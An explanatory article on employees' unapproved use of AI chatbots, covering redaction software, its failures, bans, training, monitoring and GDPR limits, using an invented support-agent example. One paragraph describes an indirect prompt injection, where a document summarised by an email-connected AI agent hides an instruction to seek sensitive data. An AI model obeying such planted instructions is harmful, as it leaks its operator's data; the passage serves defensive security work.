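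Golan also told VentureBeat that the EU's AI Act "could dwarf even the GDPR in fines", referring to the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. The AI Act's maximum fine is higher, at €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, compared with €20 million or 4% under the GDPR. But that maximum applies to practices the Act prohibits outright, such as social scoring. For most other breaches, the limit is €15 million or 3%, which is below the GDPR's maximum.

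The AI Act mostly doesn't cover the leaks that Golan describes. It regulates how companies build and use AI systems, whereas an employee who pastes a customer's complaint into an unapproved chatbot has disclosed personal data, which the GDPR covers. If the employee pastes source code that contains no personal data, neither law is likely to apply, and the company has to rely on its contracts and on trade secret law. The AI Act could apply to other kinds of shadow AI, for instance if a manager secretly used a chatbot to rank job applicants, but the problem would then be the use of AI in hiring, not the leak.

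Actual fines are also far below these limits. About a third of the breached organisations in IBM's 2025 study paid a fine, and only a quarter of those fines exceeded $250,000. Baker Donelson reports that in the 2026 edition, more than one in five organisations with a shadow AI incident paid a fine.

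## Choosing what to allow, redact and block

Once an employer knows which AI tools its staff use and roughly how much data leaks through them, it has to decide what to do with each prompt. Golan would let most prompts through and redact the parts the employer wants to keep private. He told VentureBeat that customers who did this kept their staff productive without letting sensitive data out.

### One prompt, step by step

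Take an invented example. Maya works in customer support at an online stationery shop. She opens ChatGPT in her browser and types:

> Please draft a polite reply to this customer. Helen Marsh (helen.marsh@example.com) says we charged her card, 4000 1234 5678 9010, twice on 3 March for order 48213. She wants £38 back before her rent is due on Friday.

Software like Golan's first identifies the user. It gets Maya's user group from the company's login system, and it can require her to sign in before she reaches the AI tool. The rules can differ by group. Golan told Okta that his product might respond quite differently to the chief executive than to someone in marketing who raised the same topic.

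The software then identifies the tool, because the shop might allow customers' names in its business ChatGPT account but not in a free one. Next it inspects the text. Email addresses and card numbers have recognisable patterns, but names are harder to detect because a word like "Marsh" can be a surname or a kind of landscape. SentinelOne says its product also uses context, adjusted to each client's industry and tolerance for risk.

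Finally, the software applies the employer's rule. It can log the prompt, warn Maya, alter the text or block it. A rival browser extension, Chrome Web Store's *PromptShield*, can also make the user give a reason before sending. If the rule for Maya's group is to redact, ChatGPT receives this:

> Please draft a polite reply to this customer. [NAME] ([EMAIL]) says we charged her card, [CARD NUMBER], twice on 3 March for order 48213. She wants £38 back before her rent is due on Friday.

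The model can write a decent apology from that, and Maya adds the customer's name herself. The order number can stay because an outsider can't look it up.

Prompt Security applies similar rules to answers. Its *Enterprises Gain Control Over LLM Oversharing* (2025) describes a feature for assistants, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, that can search a company's files. If Maya asked one for a colleague's performance review, Prompt Security's software would check whether her group may see it.

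### Where redaction fails

The next complaint is about an engraved pen: "You wrote Katherine. My daughter spells it Catherine." After redaction it reads "You wrote [NAME]. My daughter spells it [NAME]." The text given to the model no longer contains the mistake that Maya has to apologise for. Numbered labels would show that the names differ, but not that they differ by one letter.

Medical text is harder to redact. In *Chat First, Worry Later*, Nirschl, Glas and colleagues (2026) give a fictional prompt in which a clinician asks ChatGPT for a report on a named heart attack patient. Software could remove his name and date of birth, but someone who knows him might still recognise him from the diagnosis and admission date. Removing his symptoms and test results as well would leave nothing to report. The hospital needs either a tool it has approved for patient data or a rule against writing such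 reports with AI.

Redaction can also miss a secret. Suppose Maya adds: "Don't promise her a replacement after Easter. We're closing the Leeds warehouse then, and the staff there haven't heard yet." Her addition names no person and contains no number or password, so a pattern search would let it through. A language model that judges the meaning might catch it, but might also flag harmless messages, such as one about a colleague's surprise party.

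It is unclear how often such errors happen. Golan told Pulse 2.0 that his product had a "minimal false positive rate", but gave no number. SentinelOne's account of one customer, the personnel software company HiBob, quotes HiBob's head of security saying that everything happens with "no delay and no disruption", but it gives no error rate either. A buyer could measure the error rate by running a few hundred old prompts through the software, including some that contain secrets written in ordinary words, and counting the mistakes.

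Checking Maya's prompts also does little about what an AI agent reads elsewhere. In *Your AI Security Strategy Has a Layer Nobody Owns*, Graves, a security executive for Prompt at SentinelOne, describes an employee asking an agent with access to email and files to summarise a document. The request is harmless, but the document contains a hidden instruction to look for sensitive data. Graves therefore wants companies to record which tools the model used and what it did, and to compare that with what the operator intended.

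### The seven-part advice

People have to set rules before software can apply them. VentureBeat lists seven guidelines that Golan and WinWire's Arora give customers who discover shadow AI. The table lists them in a workable order, which differs from VentureBeat's.

| Order | Advice | Place in VentureBeat's list | Whom VentureBeat names in explaining it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reject blanket bans and provide approved tools quickly | 7 | Golan on bans, Arora on approved tools |
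| 2 | Audit the AI tools in use | 1 | Neither separately |
| 3 | Set up a central office for AI policy and reviews | 2 | Arora |
| 4 | Keep a catalogue of approved tools | 4 | Neither separately |
| 5 | Train employees with concrete examples | 5 | Arora |
| 6 | Install controls that inspect prompts | 3 | Neither separately |
| 7 | Connect AI oversight to existing risk management | 6 | Both |

VentureBeat credits only one part, the rejection of bans, to Golan alone. His company sells the controls, and most of the rest is ordinary management that a firm could do without buying his product.

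The decision on bans comes first because employees who fear punishment will hide their tools from an audit. Approved tools should come before strict controls, since blocking without an alternative amounts to a ban. The 90-day plan in TechRadar's *You fix it by making the secure option just as fast* follows much the same order: find out what people use, sort the tools by risk, then introduce approved alternatives and enforce the rules. Inspection software can still run from the start if it only logs. Work with the risk team can also begin early, but the team will have little to assess until it gets the audit's results.

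This plan is most likely to stall at the catalogue. Vanta, which sells compliance software, found that only 2% of the unapproved vendors it detected at its customers got a security review, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *When Tokenmaxxing Leads to Riskmaxxing* (2026). Approved tools also have to meet employees' needs. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* reports a survey in which 52% of employees said their employer provided approved AI tools, but just 33% said the tools fully met their needs.

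### Do blanket bans never work?

Golan says that bans increase shadow AI because employees still need the tools. Anton Chuvakin, a security adviser at Google Cloud, also expects a ban to produce more of it. He told Infosecurity Magazine's *Why Shadow AI Is the Next Big Governance Challenge for CISOs* that an employee's phone can read a work screen without any connection to the company's systems. (Google sells AI tools to businesses, so he is not a neutral witness.)

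Part of their claim is true by definition, because a ban makes all AI use unapproved. Suppose 60 people at a firm use approved AI tools and 10 use unapproved ones. The firm bans all AI, and 41% of the 70 carry on in secret. Shadow AI has grown from 10 people to 29, but total AI use has fallen from 70 people to those 29. Golan could say that the ban nearly tripled shadow AI, and the security officer could say that it stopped most people from using AI.

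The 41% is the share of employees who find a way around blocked applications, according to UpGuard's *68% of Security Leaders Admit to Unauthorized AI Usage* (2025). UpGuard concludes that blocking cannot solve the problem. Its web page for the same research, *The State of Shadow AI*, gives the share as 45%. By either figure, more than half of employees did not report getting around a block.

Evasion appears more persistent in Vanta's records. At its average customer, employees reinstall tools more than 100 times a month after the security team has revoked them. Vanta acknowledges that this pattern depends on the controls in place. A company that revokes access without preventing new sign-ups hasn't really blocked the tool. The average also doesn't show how many revocations lasted.

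Some employees use AI tools even when their companies ban them. Tanium's *Employees Are Embracing Shadow AI and Putting Company Data at Risk* cites a Salesforce survey in which 40% of workers admitted using banned AI tools. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), an interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals, found secret use among the eight participants whose companies disallowed AI. Some relied on it to keep up in meetings where following the chat window would otherwise take many keystrokes. One participant with some authority over colleagues had "turned a blind eye" to their use. A ban is harder on such employees than on most people, and their managers may not want to enforce it.

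Researchers have also studied national bans. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, examined Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT and found increased use of tools for getting around internet blocks. They also found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, but the paper that replaced it, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), reached different results on productivity. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) reports that scientists used ChatGPT more in countries where it was prohibited. Of this evidence, that finding is the closest to Golan's claim that bans increase use. But scientists in those countries may use ChatGPT more because they need more help with writing in English, and a government cannot control a person's computer as closely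 as an employer can.

The best independent workplace survey suggests otherwise, although it doesn't test bans directly. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) analysed answers from 25,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations, collected in late 2024. Where employers didn't encourage chatbots, provide them or train staff to use them, 41% of workers had used one at work. Where employers encouraged use but did nothing more, 76% had. The first group includes employers who had no plans for chatbots as well as those who banned them, so 41% isn't the rate under a ban, but it does show that many employees hold back without an employer's support. Only about 6% of employers prohibited chatbots, and bans persisted in some jobs that handle sensitive data or require high accuracy, such as financial advice and law. Golan's story of a customer that became more productive once it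 stopped blocking AI tools also suggests that the block had kept employees from using AI.

Whether a ban or redaction leaks less data depends on how many employees evade the ban and how many sensitive prompts the redaction misses. Suppose a firm's staff would leak 100 sensitive prompts a month with no controls. If 41% of them evade a ban and keep prompting as before, 41 prompts leak. Redaction does better if it misses fewer than 41 in every 100. But allowing AI also increases its use, and if the number of prompts triples, redaction has to miss fewer than about 14 in 100. A good product might manage that, but Golan hasn't published a miss rate to check. A ban also has the disadvantage that the employer can't see the 41 leaks.

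Narrow bans avoid much of this problem. A firm that blocks an obscure summarising tool but provides ChatGPT Enterprise still gives its staff a way to get summaries. It can also ban a kind of data, such as passwords, from all AI tools, or limit a rule to certain groups. Cloudflare gives an example of a rule that stops engineering, marketing, product and finance staff from sending ChatGPT prompts that might return personal data. An article for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, recommends changing the default from "no until approved" to "yes unless red-flagged", which still allows outright bans. Chuvakin adds an exception process for low-risk uses of consumer tools. These approaches are consistent with Golan's view, since he objects only to *blanket* bans and his own software can block prompts. It would be safer, though, to say that blanket bans "rarely work completely" than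 that they "never work".

### What training changes

Arora told VentureBeat that "policy is worthless if employees don't understand it", but training them seems to make shadow AI worse. In UpGuard's survey of 1,020 employees in the United States and Britain, the 40% who had received AI safety training were also the most frequent users of unapproved tools. UpGuard's head of research, Greg Pollock, said that training "increases" shadow AI.

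The survey can't show that, because the heavy use may have come first. People who use AI all day may be more likely to sign up for a course, and companies may train the departments where they have already found a problem. CIO Dive quotes UpGuard's more careful wording, that people who *reported* understanding the security requirements also reported regular use of unapproved tools. Those people may not have understood the requirements as well as they thought. UpGuard also writes that 40% of employees recall training and 40% use unapproved tools daily, but these aren't necessarily the same people. UpGuard sells software that coaches employees while they work, so it benefits if buyers lose faith in courses.

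A company could test the effect of training by giving it to a randomly chosen half of its departments this spring and to the rest in the autumn. In the summer, it could compare what the two groups sent to unapproved tools. The content matters more than the number of visits, because an employee who learns to leave out customers' names may leak less even while using AI more.

Nirschl and colleagues offer some support for that possibility. They surveyed 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT at work. Those whose organisations had AI policies knew more about how ChatGPT stores and processes data, and used it for a wider range of tasks. This is also a correlation, and knowledge was low overall. Privacy worries reduced use mainly where there was no policy, perhaps because people there had to rely on their own judgement.

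Companies can also train employees just before they send a prompt. HiBob's employees see a small warning in the browser when their text looks sensitive. For Maya, a warning beside the card number is probably more useful than a training slide she saw in January, although she will learn to dismiss warnings that appear too often.

### What monitoring costs employees

Golan told Okta that his software shows the administrator who sent each prompt, to which tool and when. Security staff want this detail to trace leaks, but people also ask chatbots about a worrying lump, a bullying manager or the wording of a resignation letter. Prompt Security discloses in the Chrome Web Store that its extension handles "personal communications", and declares that it does not use the data for purposes unrelated to the extension's core function. That declaration applies only to the vendor and doesn't limit what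 a manager who gets hold of the log could do with it.

European law restricts such monitoring. Under the GDPR, an employer needs a legal basis for it and may collect only what the purpose requires. Consent is rarely a sound basis, because an employee can't easily refuse an employer. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had read an engineer's private messages on an account opened for work, and then dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights ruled that Romania had failed to protect his private life, because its courts had not properly examined whether the employer had warned him about the extent of the monitoring or could have used a less intrusive method. An employer that stores every prompt in full would face the same questions.

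In Germany, works councils, which represent a company's employees, have a say over technical systems that can monitor staff. US law gives employers more freedom, though New York State requires them to tell new employees in writing about electronic monitoring. A log that reveals who asked a chatbot how to organise a union could also cause legal problems for a US employer, because federal labour law protects the right to organise.

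Logging also creates a new collection of secrets. If the software masks Maya's card number on its way to ChatGPT but saves the original prompt as evidence, the number is now in the log. The imaginary firm of 100 people with 16 violations a day would collect about 4,000 such prompts in a year, and an intruder would find them already separated from the harmless ones. Prompt Security lets customers send audit records to their central security log system, which could create more copies and let more people read them. Still, Diana Kelley of the AI security company Noma Security told Infosecurity Magazine that companies should log what goes into and comes out of AI tools so that they can investigate incidents.

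Employers can reduce these risks. Cloudflare encrypts logged prompts and answers with a key from the customer, so the employer can read them but Cloudflare can't. PromptShield checks the text inside the browser before the user submits it, which avoids sending the whole prompt to another company for checking. But a small program on a laptop may be worse than a large model at noticing something like the warehouse closure.

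The employer can also store less. Maya's entry might read "support team, ChatGPT, card number masked, 10:14", without her name or the text, and the employer could delete it after a month. It could save full prompts only for serious violations and require two people to approve opening them. But if news of the warehouse closure got out, the employer couldn't tell from the short log whether the leak had gone through ChatGPT.

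The employer should tell staff what it records, who can read the records and for how long. Users should at least know that the software is there, though HiBob's head of security praises it as something they "don't even have to think about". Telling staff may send some of them back to using AI on their phones, as a ban does. The rules should also cover senior staff, since CIO Dive reports that executives had the highest rate of regular shadow AI use in UpGuard's survey.

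### Making the case to executives

Golan told VentureBeat that the security chiefs who are most successful at getting this spending approved present it as "a natural extension of existing data protection mandates". They tell executives that the company already has to protect its data, its intellectual property and its users' trust, and that prompts are a new way to lose them. By contrast, Golan said his own strategy was to build a new category with a new budget.

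The argument is sound for personal data, which the GDPR already requires the company to protect, but weaker for source code, where any duty to protect it usually comes from contracts.

Executives who treat the purchase as data protection should also ask, as with any such product, whether the data loss prevention software they already own could do the job, how many sensitive prompts the new product misses, and what it does with the prompts it stores. The data protection mandate also covers employees' personal data, so the budget should include the cost of protecting the prompt log.
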